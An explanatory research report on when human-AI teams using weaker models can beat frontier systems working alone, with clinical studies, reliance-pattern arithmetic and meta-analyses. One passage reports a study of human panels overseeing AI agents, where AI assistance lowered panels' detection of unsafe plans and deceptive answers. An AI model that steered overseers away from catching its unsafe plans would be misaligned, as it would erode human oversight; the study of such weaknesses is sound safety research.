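# When people working with weaker AI models match or beat autonomous frontier systems

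## What is being compared, and why most studies do not compare it

Many organisations do not use the most capable AI systems for some of their work, for reasons of privacy, cost or law, and give their staff a less capable model instead. The practical question is whether a person working with the weaker model can do as well as the stronger system would on its own.

Hospitals are probably the clearest case. A large language model usually runs on its developer's computers, so a doctor who asks one about a patient sends the patient's details outside the hospital. Hospitals in many countries forbid this, according to Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*. Their hospital, in Bonn, instead runs an open-weight model on its own server. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with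 the hardware can run a copy. In July 2025, 22 radiologists there used the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 for a week on jobs such as correcting and translating reports. The hospital did not allow the model to make clinical decisions alone. Of the 16 radiologists who had the model draft conclusions from findings, three reported errors that could have harmed a patient if nobody had corrected them. Hokkaido University Hospital has run a newer open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, inside its closed network since September 2026, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

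Each of those hospitals has a server with eight data-centre processors. Smaller institutions may have much less computing power, a problem that *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) raises for dental schools and practice networks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested it on 207 radiology cases, each with a list of possible diagnoses. The model chose correctly in 80.7% of cases, compared with 91.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hospitals cannot run on their own machines.

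Suppose a hospital is allowed to use only gpt-oss-20b, with a doctor reading every answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer the same cases alone elsewhere. The doctor would have to make up the 11-point gap between the models. No doctor took part in Munim and colleagues' study, so its results don't show whether that would happen.

A *frontier system* is one of the most capable AI systems at the time of a study. A *weaker model* is clearly less capable than the frontier system of the same date because it is older, smaller or open-weight. The *capability gap* is the difference between their accuracies when each works alone. A system is *autonomous* when it goes from task to finished result with no human judgement in between. A *team* is a person and a model that together produce one answer.

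The hospital in this example excludes the frontier system by its own rule, but developers and governments can also deny people access. A *restricted-access regime* is any arrangement by which a developer or a government limits who may use the strongest models, or the chips that run them. People without access work with whatever weaker model they can get, so how much is lost because of the restriction depends partly on how well they do with that model.

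### Five arms

To answer the hospital's question fully, a study would have to score five conditions on the same cases: the doctor alone, the weaker model alone, the doctor with the weaker model, the frontier system alone, and the doctor with the frontier system.

Different pairs of arms answer different questions. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that it does better than both the person alone and its own model alone. Many researchers call synergy complementarity, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of average error $L$:

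$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{model}})$$

That formula includes only one model. This report uses *direct comparison* to mean scoring a person with a weaker model against a stronger model alone, on the same tasks. A direct comparison can give a different result from a test of synergy. The invented figures below give the number of correct answers out of 100 cases for three doctors who have the same two models.

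| Arm | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 75 | 70 | 95 |
| Weaker model alone | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Doctor with weaker model | 85 | 77 | 94 |
| Frontier system alone | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Doctor with frontier system | 91 | 88 | 96 |

Doctor A's team has synergy because it scores 85, while the doctor alone scores 75 and the weaker model alone scores 80. It still scores 7 points below the frontier system. Suppose Doctor A corrected 9 of the weaker model's errors and spoiled 4 of its correct answers. The *net correction* is then 5 points, while the capability gap between the two models is 12. A team beats the frontier system only when its net correction is larger than the capability gap.

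Doctor B gets 7 more cases right with the model than without it, which counts as augmentation. But the model alone would have scored 80, so B would have done better to accept all its answers. A study that tested B with and without the model, but not the model alone, would report B's result as a success.

Doctor C is a specialist who outscores both models. Working with the weaker model lowers C's score by one point, so this team has neither synergy nor augmentation, but it still beats the frontier system by 2 points. Synergy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the result that matters to the hospital.

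If a restriction were lifted, many hospitals would presumably give the frontier system to their doctors rather than let it work alone. The loss from the restriction would then be the difference between the third and fifth rows, which is 6 cases for A, 11 for B and only 2 for C.

The usual definition of synergy compares the team with whichever member has the higher total, here 80. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, which takes the better of the two members on each case and then averages. Suppose that Doctor A and the weaker model, each working alone, are both right on 62 of the cases. Then at least one of them is right on 93 (75 plus 80 minus 62), and 93 is the stricter benchmark. The paper proves that a team cannot beat this benchmark if it only ever picks one of its members' two answers. The hospital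 can therefore treat 93 as a ceiling if A only chooses between the two answers, and even perfect choices would beat the frontier system by just one case.

Real doctors make two kinds of error when deciding whether to follow a model's advice. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. It replaces right answers with wrong ones, and is one way a team can score below its own model, as Doctor B's does. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's wrong advice when one's own judgement or the evidence would have led to the right answer. It leaves the model's errors uncorrected, so the team's score moves towards the model's own.

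Some designs use *deferral*, where a rule rather than the doctor determines case by case whether the model or the doctor answers. When the doctor has the last word, the review counts as *meaningful oversight* only if the doctor has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when it matters.

### What the studies measure

Much of the evidence on teams comes from studies in medicine of *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. Examples include sepsis alerts and language models that propose a diagnosis.

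Medicine suits this kind of research because many medical questions have answers that can be checked against a reference diagnosis, doctors already do the task without help, so the person-alone arm reflects real practice, and medical researchers are used to running trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, 88 of them on diagnosis. Of those 88, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI. In 42 of the 67, several readers judged the cases or the same clinicians worked both with and without AI, often with a gap in between so that their memory of the cases would fade.

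Of the 140 studies in the same review, 86 compared people alone with people using AI. Of the 67 diagnostic comparisons, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. So even in diagnosis, the best-covered part of the best-covered field, only a little over half of the comparative studies could test for synergy. A study with all three arms still can't show how people using AI compare with a stronger model unless it also tests that model.

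Strong and colleagues count 121 of the 140 studies as positive. Most of these show a benefit over people working alone, on whatever outcome each study's researchers chose, and Strong and colleagues warn against reading the count as an estimate of how well teams perform. They also cite an earlier analysis of 52 clinical studies in which full complementarity was uncommon.

Studies probably omit these arms for practical reasons. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool mainly wants to know whether its doctors do better with it. A second team arm needs more doctors, or the same doctors for longer. Running a stronger model alone on the same cases is easier, and researchers could do it years later if the original team kept the cases and the grading rules. However, published cases can end up in the training data of later models. Munim and colleagues guarded against this by using only cases released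 after their models' training data ended.

### Joining scores from separate studies

Filling a missing arm with a number from elsewhere can mislead. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), eight doctors and several AI systems conducted 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Working alone, the doctors named the reference diagnosis as their first choice in 57.0% of cases. Comparing that with the 80.7% for gpt-oss-20b makes a model on a consumer graphics card seem to beat a doctor by almost 24 percentage points.

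It does not show that. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a good check because it was tested in both studies (as a preview version in the Polish one). It scored 91.8% on the radiology cases and 66.7% in the consultations. That 25-point difference for nominally the same model is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on the radiology cases, which was under 16 points. The difference in tasks very likely explains most of it. In the radiology study, the model was given the findings and a list of candidate diagnoses, while in the consultations it had to work out what to ask.

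Studies also differ in how answers are graded. Nkansah and colleagues used the same cases and definitions throughout, but reviewers assessed the answers in two blocks. The first contained answers from the doctors and from Doctorina, a commercial product whose makers co-wrote the paper, and the second contained answers from the general-purpose models. The paper treats comparisons across the two blocks as exploratory. That caution, if warranted, applies even more to comparisons between separate studies.

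The choice of outcome measure can change who scores higher. The doctors trailed Gemini by almost 10 points on first-choice diagnoses, but led it by 85.0% to 78.7% when diagnoses from the reference list of alternatives also counted.

Results also depend on which people a study recruits. Doctorina's lead over individual doctors ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points, with about 30 cases per doctor. Some of that variation is noise, but a study that happened to recruit doctors from one end of the range would give a very different picture of what a person adds. None of these doctors worked with a model, so the study has no team arm either.

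### Frontier and open-weight models in December 2026

The remaining problem is the date of the model, and it is a large one because models change so fast. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare releases over time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. They may also be harder for a checker to catch.

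Leading AI models still have gaps when tested on real work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees.

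Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by months. Raschka measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. The lag varies with the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* gives 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

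These figures describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive servers. Models that fit on one graphics card are usually further behind, although the gap can shrink or disappear on a narrow task. When Munim and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b further on diagnostic cases, its score rose from 80.7% to 86.5%. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026), several small models with extra training beat commercial models without it at triage and at choosing a specialist, but diagnosis remained harder. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a small model that matched a leading hosted one at extracting data from radiology reports. In the Polish consultations, the open-weight Kimi K3 named the reference diagnosis more often than Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini. A general index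 can suggest which model is weaker, but the capability gap has to be measured on the task itself.

A small gap between models also doesn't guarantee good answers. On cancer treatment decisions, the best open-weight model in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) had an accuracy of 0.325 and the best closed model 0.372, so a team could beat both and still get most decisions wrong.

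Results from 2023 and 2024 therefore become outdated quickly. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. Kimi K2.6, the model on Hokkaido's server, scores about 152, and GPT-6 Astra scores 166, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI likens an 8-point difference to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A trial that treated GPT-4 as the frontier system therefore tested a much weaker model than a hospital can now run on its own server. Its accuracy figures are little help with the choice a hospital faces in December 2026. Its findings on how doctors treat right and wrong advice may hold up longer, though doctors could well behave differently with a model that seldom makes an obvious mistake.

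## The condition a team must meet to beat a stronger model

A person can improve on a model's answers only by changing some of them. On a yes-or-no question, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so the person's net effect is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes each case with three digits, which record whether the person's first judgement, the model's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 101, a doctor reads a scan correctly, sees wrong advice and keeps the right answer. In pattern 010, the doctor starts out wrong, gets the right advice and rejects it.

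Campagner and colleagues call the eight possible combinations *reliance patterns*. Researchers can only record them if the person commits to an answer before seeing the model's, as clinicians did in all seven studies the paper reanalyses. The table gives the counts for two of these studies, one on knee MRI scans and one on video clips of colorectal lesions.

| Pattern | First judgement | Model's advice | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
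|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

### Beating one's own model

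Most of the paper's results assume *Agreement*, which means that when the person and the model give the same answer, that answer is final. This rules out patterns 001 and 110. Doctors sometimes break the rule, presumably because they take a second look, but in the MRI study they did so in only 12 of 1,548 cases.

Under Agreement, the final decision differs from the model's advice only when the person overrules it. *Human Correction* is the condition that more of these overrides are right than wrong:

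$$\Pr(101) > \Pr(010)$$

*Algorithmic Correction* concerns the cases where the person gives up a first answer and takes the model's. More of these switches must be right than wrong:

$$\Pr(011) > \Pr(100)$$

Theorem 1 in the paper states that, given Agreement, a team has synergy exactly when both conditions hold. The team's answers differ from the model's only on the overrides, so the team outscores the model if and only if good overrides outnumber bad ones. The team's answers differ from the unaided person's only on the switches, so the same argument applies to that comparison.

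Under Proposition 2, when the model is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient for synergy, because a team that beats the model must also beat the person.

### Beating a stronger one

Campagner and colleagues don't consider a second model, but the condition for beating one follows from their definitions. The team is right in every pattern that ends in 1, and the weaker model is right in every pattern with a 1 in the middle. Subtracting the model's accuracy from the team's cancels 011 and 111 and leaves the net correction:

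$$N = \Pr(001) + \Pr(101) - \Pr(010) - \Pr(110)$$

With $G$ for the capability gap, the condition from the previous section becomes

$$N > G$$

Under Agreement, Human Correction is the same condition with $G$ set to zero. Beating a stronger model takes more of the same skill. Only the frontier system's total score matters here, not which cases it gets wrong.

In the colorectal study, the tool alone was right in 72.9% of cases, the endoscopists' first judgements in 76.9% and their final decisions in 80.2%. Good overrides (101) made up 9.0% of all cases and bad ones (010) 2.4%. The endoscopists also sometimes dropped an answer that they and the tool had both given, which fixed an error in 2.3% of cases and introduced one in 1.6%. Net correction, the team's gain over the tool alone, was therefore 7.3 points. The team would beat an autonomous system only if that system scored below 80.2% on the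 same clips.

In the knee MRI study, the tool scored 80.2% and the team 77.3%. Good overrides made up 13.0% of cases, more than in the colorectal study, but bad ones made up 15.4%. Net correction was −3.0 points. The radiologists did slightly better with the tool than without it (76.3%), but a hospital would have got more right answers by accepting all the tool's answers. A team that scores lower than its own tool can't beat a stronger model.

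It helps to split net correction into two parts, namely how often the person and the model disagree and what the person does then. Let $k_1$ be the share of right first judgements that the person keeps when the advice is wrong, and $k_0$ the share of wrong first judgements that the person keeps when the advice is right. Under Agreement, and with * standing for either digit,

$$N = k_1 \Pr(10*) - k_0 \Pr(01*)$$

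For the best possible person, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_0 = 0$, so $N$ equals $\Pr(10*)$, the share of cases that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. This is the ceiling from Ferrario's case-by-case benchmark, expressed as a gain over the model.

The condition can be hard to meet. In the radiology cases in the previous section, the smaller model was wrong 19.3% of the time and trailed the frontier system by 11.1 percentage points. To match the frontier system, a doctor who never changed a right answer to a wrong one would have to correct 58% of the smaller model's errors. That share rises to 78% if the doctor changes one in twenty of the model's right answers to wrong ones.

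### The seven clinical studies

The table below gives the same quantities for all seven studies, calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report. The last two columns are $k_1$ and $k_0$.

| Study | Tool | Doctors first | Tool alone | Team | Net correction | Kept when right | Kept when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | −3.0 | 91% | 84% |
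| ECG reading | simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | −3.6 | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | −5.6 | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | −0.5 | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | +4.3 | 78% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | +10.4 | 90% | 19% |
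| Colorectal endoscopy | real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | +7.3 | 64% | 23% |

All seven studies show augmentation, because doctors did better with the tool than without it. Only the last three show synergy, and in those three the doctors alone were more accurate than the tool. In the other four the tool was more accurate, and Human Correction failed each time.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong tool can suppress the corrections a team needs because people come to rely on it too much.

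The counts don't fit that explanation very well. In the four studies without synergy, doctors kept 85% to 91% of their right judgements when the tool was wrong, so they rarely gave in to it. Most of the damage came from rejecting good advice. In the MRI study, doctors rejected good advice 238 times and gave up a right first judgement for bad advice only 21 times. In the other three studies, the ratio was between about 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

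How often the person is right when they disagree with the tool seems to explain most of the pattern. A more accurate tool is right in most disagreements, so a person who overrules it must be more selective just to match its accuracy. In the bleeding study, the tool was right in 2.1 disagreements for every one that the doctor got right. For a positive net correction, doctors there had to keep their right answers more than 2.1 times as often as their wrong ones, but they kept them only 1.3 times as often. Doctors in the ulcerative colitis study were less selective (1.2) but still had synergy because they were right in a larger share of the disagreements.

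The endoscopists in the colorectal study kept right answers 2.7 times as often as wrong ones. If the doctors in the four failed studies had been that selective, they would have beaten their tools in all four. Synergy is therefore harder when the tool is better than the doctors, but these numbers give no reason to think it is impossible.

This evidence doesn't test the theory, because the theorems are true by arithmetic and any data would have obeyed them. Campagner and colleagues say they didn't design the analysis as a controlled validation. To show that a stronger tool causes fewer corrections, a study would have to vary the tool's accuracy while keeping the doctors and cases the same, and none did. Five of the seven studies used a simulated tool. When researchers choose which cases the tool gets wrong, its errors may overlap with doctors' errors more or less than a real model's would.

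The counts for knee MRI, ECGs and X-rays exceed the number of clinicians multiplied by the number of cases that the paper reports (288 against 84 for the X-rays), perhaps because some clinicians judged the same case more than once. The X-ray result is the largest gain in the table but rests on very few images, so it deserves the least weight.

### Why the errors have to differ

The share of cases that a person can rescue, $\Pr(10*)$, depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are statistically independent, the doctor is right and the model wrong in 16% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, that share is zero. Researchers often measure the overlap as a correlation between errors. A correlation of 0.41 leaves 9.4% of cases to rescue, and 0.60 leaves 6.4%. Both are smaller than the 11-point gap in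 the radiology example, so even a doctor who always knew when to overrule the model would fall short of the frontier system.

Those two correlations come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), for which 416 online raters answered 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or a model's answer is deceptive. The errors of three-rater panels correlated at about 0.41 with those of Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini, while the two models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. A panel therefore added more new information to a model's judgement than a second model did, even though the panels were slightly less accurate than Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%).

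The panels were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. That is much higher than Sonnet's own score, but it is the most anyone could get by choosing between the two answers, so a stronger model that scored 80% alone would still do better.

Raters' errors became more like Sonnet's once they saw its suggestions. Without help, panels correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, that fell to 20.6%, while their accuracy rose on the questions that Sonnet got right. Their overall accuracy with the suggestions was 61.7%, 3.6 points below Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, and on two of the eight datasets Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it advised the raters. Still, the result suggests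 that a correlation measured between people and models working separately will overstate how many of the model's errors the same people can correct when they work with it.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to derive an exact bound on the effect of overlapping errors. They consider rules that combine the partners' answers and stated confidence into a team answer. They argue that no such rule can beat the better partner above a certain error correlation, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both partners are unsure and confidence no longer shows who is right.

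The general direction seems correct, but the exact threshold is doubtful. The formula applies only to partners of roughly equal accuracy who do little better than chance, and the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about whether higher accuracy raises or lowers the threshold. A strict cut-off also fails when two partners are equally accurate. Each is then right in half of their disagreements, so going with the more confident one helps as long as confidence carries any information about who is right in those cases. The argument also leaves out discussion, through which partners can reach an answer neither began with.

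*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who doesn't know how good the model is, as is true of most people who get a new model every few months. It proves that if the person's errors and the model's are negatively correlated, the person can always gain by giving the model's forecasts a little weight, provided those forecasts carry at least some known minimum of signal. If the errors are positively correlated, the more they overlap, the better the model or the worse the person must be for a gain to be guaranteed.

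They then measured the correlation for forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5. It was 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. In 12 attempts with different prompts, the correlation became negative only once, when the prompt told GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian about the experiments. With that prompt, GPT-5's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490. So a model's forecasts can become less accurate on their own but marginally more useful when combined with people's. The effect is tiny, and the people in this dataset were far better forecasters than the model.

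Overlap also causes errors when people fail to notice it. A doctor and a model may both base a diagnosis on the same blood test. If the doctor treats the model's opinion as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake by defining the benefit of advice as the new information it carries minus the loss from misusing it.

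In the theoretical model, even weak advice helps when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI model makes the person worse, while advice from a better one produces synergy. When overlap is high, advice never helps, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually wins if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This result covers one kind of mistake and assumes that overlap stays roughly constant as AI models improve. If it holds, a team will eventually lose its lead over its own AI model, and it will lose its lead over a stronger one sooner.

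### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

A fixed policy, such as always giving the doctor's view and the model's view equal weight, does not avoid these problems in the framework of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022). The paper sorts cases into types and assumes that the team's average error on each type lies between the person's and the model's. If the person's weight is the same for every type, the team's overall error is a weighted average of the two overall errors, so it can't be lower than both. The team also can't beat both partners if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type.

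Their example has doctors who grade the severity of a disease, with errors measured in grades and two equally common types of patient.

| | Doctor | Algorithm | Doctor's weight | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The team beats both partners because it gives the doctor's judgment a high weight on the type of patient the doctor judges well. With equal weights throughout, its error would be 0.625. Donahue and colleagues also give an example in which both partners do worse on the same type of patient and the team still beats them both. The gain depends on whether the better partner changes from one type to the other, and whether the person can tell.

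The impossibility result applies to weights on errors, not to averages of the predictions themselves. If a doctor estimates a dose that is too high and a model estimates one that is too low, the midpoint may be closer to the right dose than either estimate. Ferrario proves that blending numerical estimates this way can beat even a benchmark that takes the better partner's estimate in every case, but a yes-or-no diagnosis has no midpoint to use.

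Another natural policy is to go with whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can do worse than either partner alone, even if both are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. In an invented example of this, a doctor and a model assess the same 20 patients, and each gives ten of them a 90% chance of illness and the other ten a 40% chance.

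- Both say 90% for nine patients, all of whom are ill.
- Both say 40% for another nine, of whom four are ill.
- For the last two patients, one partner says 90% and the other 40%, once each way round. Both patients are healthy.

Each partner is perfectly calibrated. Of the ten patients each partner gives a 90% chance of being ill, nine are ill, and of the ten given a 40% chance, four are. If a probability above one half counts as a diagnosis, each partner is right about 15 of the 20 patients. Following the more confident partner gets both disputed patients wrong, so the team is right about only 14. Each partner's 90% is accurate across those ten patients but misleading for the one the other partner disagrees about.

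The theorem shows that any fixed rule that uses only the partners' calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Campagner and colleagues describe it as a result about rules that use only overall accuracy, but it covers more rules than that. A team can avoid the problem by learning from past cases who tends to be right when the two disagree, or by using something about the case that the probabilities leave out, as a person who looks at the patient can.

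### Broken legs

Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A team can safely follow one partner by default if the other overrules it only when certain. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg, a fact the formula doesn't include, can be certain that he won't.

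A person who overrules the model only in broken-leg cases produces some 101 reliance patterns and almost no 010s. Net correction is then sure to be positive, but it can't exceed the share of cases that are broken legs. Closing an 11-point gap this way would require the weaker model to make an obvious, correctable error in at least 11 of every 100 cases. A weaker model presumably makes more such errors than a strong one, but many of its errors won't be obvious. To close a large gap, the person will usually have to overrule the model without being certain it is wrong, and bad overrides will then start to reduce net correction.

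Older research on formulas gives some reason to doubt that people do this well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compared professional judgement with mechanical prediction across 136 studies of topics such as diagnosis, parole and success in training. The formula did clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the professionals did clearly better in 8. In most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more, so they had many chances to notice a decisive fact that the formula left out.

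These studies compared professionals with formulas. The professionals didn't get to see a formula's answer and overrule it, so the studies don't measure net correction. They do show that people can have extra information and still use it poorly.

### What the formula leaves out

Net correction counts every error equally. If missing a cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, a doctor who catches one missed cancer and causes nine false alarms has done some good overall, despite a net correction of −8 cases. This can be fixed by weighting each case by how harmful an error on it would be, for both the team and the frontier system. The weighting would matter in a study by Shi and colleagues, where panels without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one dataset of AI agents' plans. With two kinds of AI assistance, panels recognised 81.2% and 84.9% respectively, though their accuracy on safe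 plans rose. Either kind of assistance would therefore be a poor choice for an overseer who mainly needs to catch dangerous plans.

Averages can also hide which people the errors affect. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a team with synergy always does worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. In their example, the team does worse on type 2 patients, whom the doctor graded well when working alone.

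The formula also leaves out time. A doctor who takes ten minutes to gain a point counts the same as one who takes ten seconds, although the frontier system working alone would take none of the doctor's time. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should report the effort behind a gain as well as its size, because a design that relies on constant monitoring or long deliberation may just move the burden onto its users. They also point out that such measures depend on knowing the right answers. A hospital can calculate its net correction on past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but a doctor can't use the result to decide whether to overrule the model on the next patient.

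The formula also requires answers that can be marked right or wrong. The eight patterns assume a yes-or-no question, where two partners who are both wrong must have given the same answer. When there are many possible diagnoses, they can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement may prompt the doctor to find a third, correct answer. A legal brief or a piece of software can be good in some respects and poor in others, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong. Researchers can still have judges score the work and compare the team's average with each model's. But an average doesn't separate the person's improvements from the changes that made the work worse, and judges may disagree about which changes were improvements.

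## Experiments and records in which the model's strength varies

In the seven clinical studies above, teams had synergy only where the doctors were more accurate than their tool. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern after pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team, so the pooled results can test for synergy, but they are not direct comparisons.

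The experiments used different measures, so the paper converts each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone and 0.23 below whichever partner was better alone. The gap between teams and the better partner varies a lot with the kind of experiment.

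| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When the AI was better than the people working with it, they gained a lot, scoring 0.74 above their unaided level, but they scored below the AI alone and so below any stronger model.

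The difference between decision tasks and creative tasks is statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks is not, and it is based on only 34 results. The comparison also slightly understates how well teams do, because both partners' scores are noisy and the higher one, which serves as the baseline, is sometimes high by luck.

### The same tool on two tasks

The 106 experiments differ in many ways besides who was stronger, so something else could explain the split. In one set of experiments in the collection, Cabrera and colleagues kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

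On net, human corrections therefore left the review team 4 points below its own model working alone, and the bird team 17 points above its model. A stronger model would have had to score above 90% to beat the bird team.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. A simpler explanation, given in the previous section for the clinical studies, is that people who are better at the task are right more often when they disagree with the AI, so they need less judgement about when to trust it.

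In the bird task, people must have been able to tell fairly often whether their own answer or the AI's was better. They scored 90% with the AI, compared with 81% on their own and 73% for the AI alone. If they had kept their own answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who was right, they would have scored between 73% and 81%. The review result can be explained without this ability, because following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would have produced exactly the observed 69%. So at least in these two tasks, the people who were more skilled at the task also seem to have used the AI better. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type, which may have helped.

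### Later evidence on generative AI

The 2024 analysis covers studies published up to seven months after ChatGPT's release. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments used simple classifiers and may not describe work with current systems. In over 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. With a language model, the person can also ask for reasons, add information or request another attempt.

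In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better partner. The second difference shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments, and its interval for the full set (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one. The result is therefore not good evidence that teams have become worse, but it does count against the hope that conversation with a language model would be enough to produce synergy.

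Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, which is needed to test for synergy. The experiments that produced those 171 results may differ from the rest.

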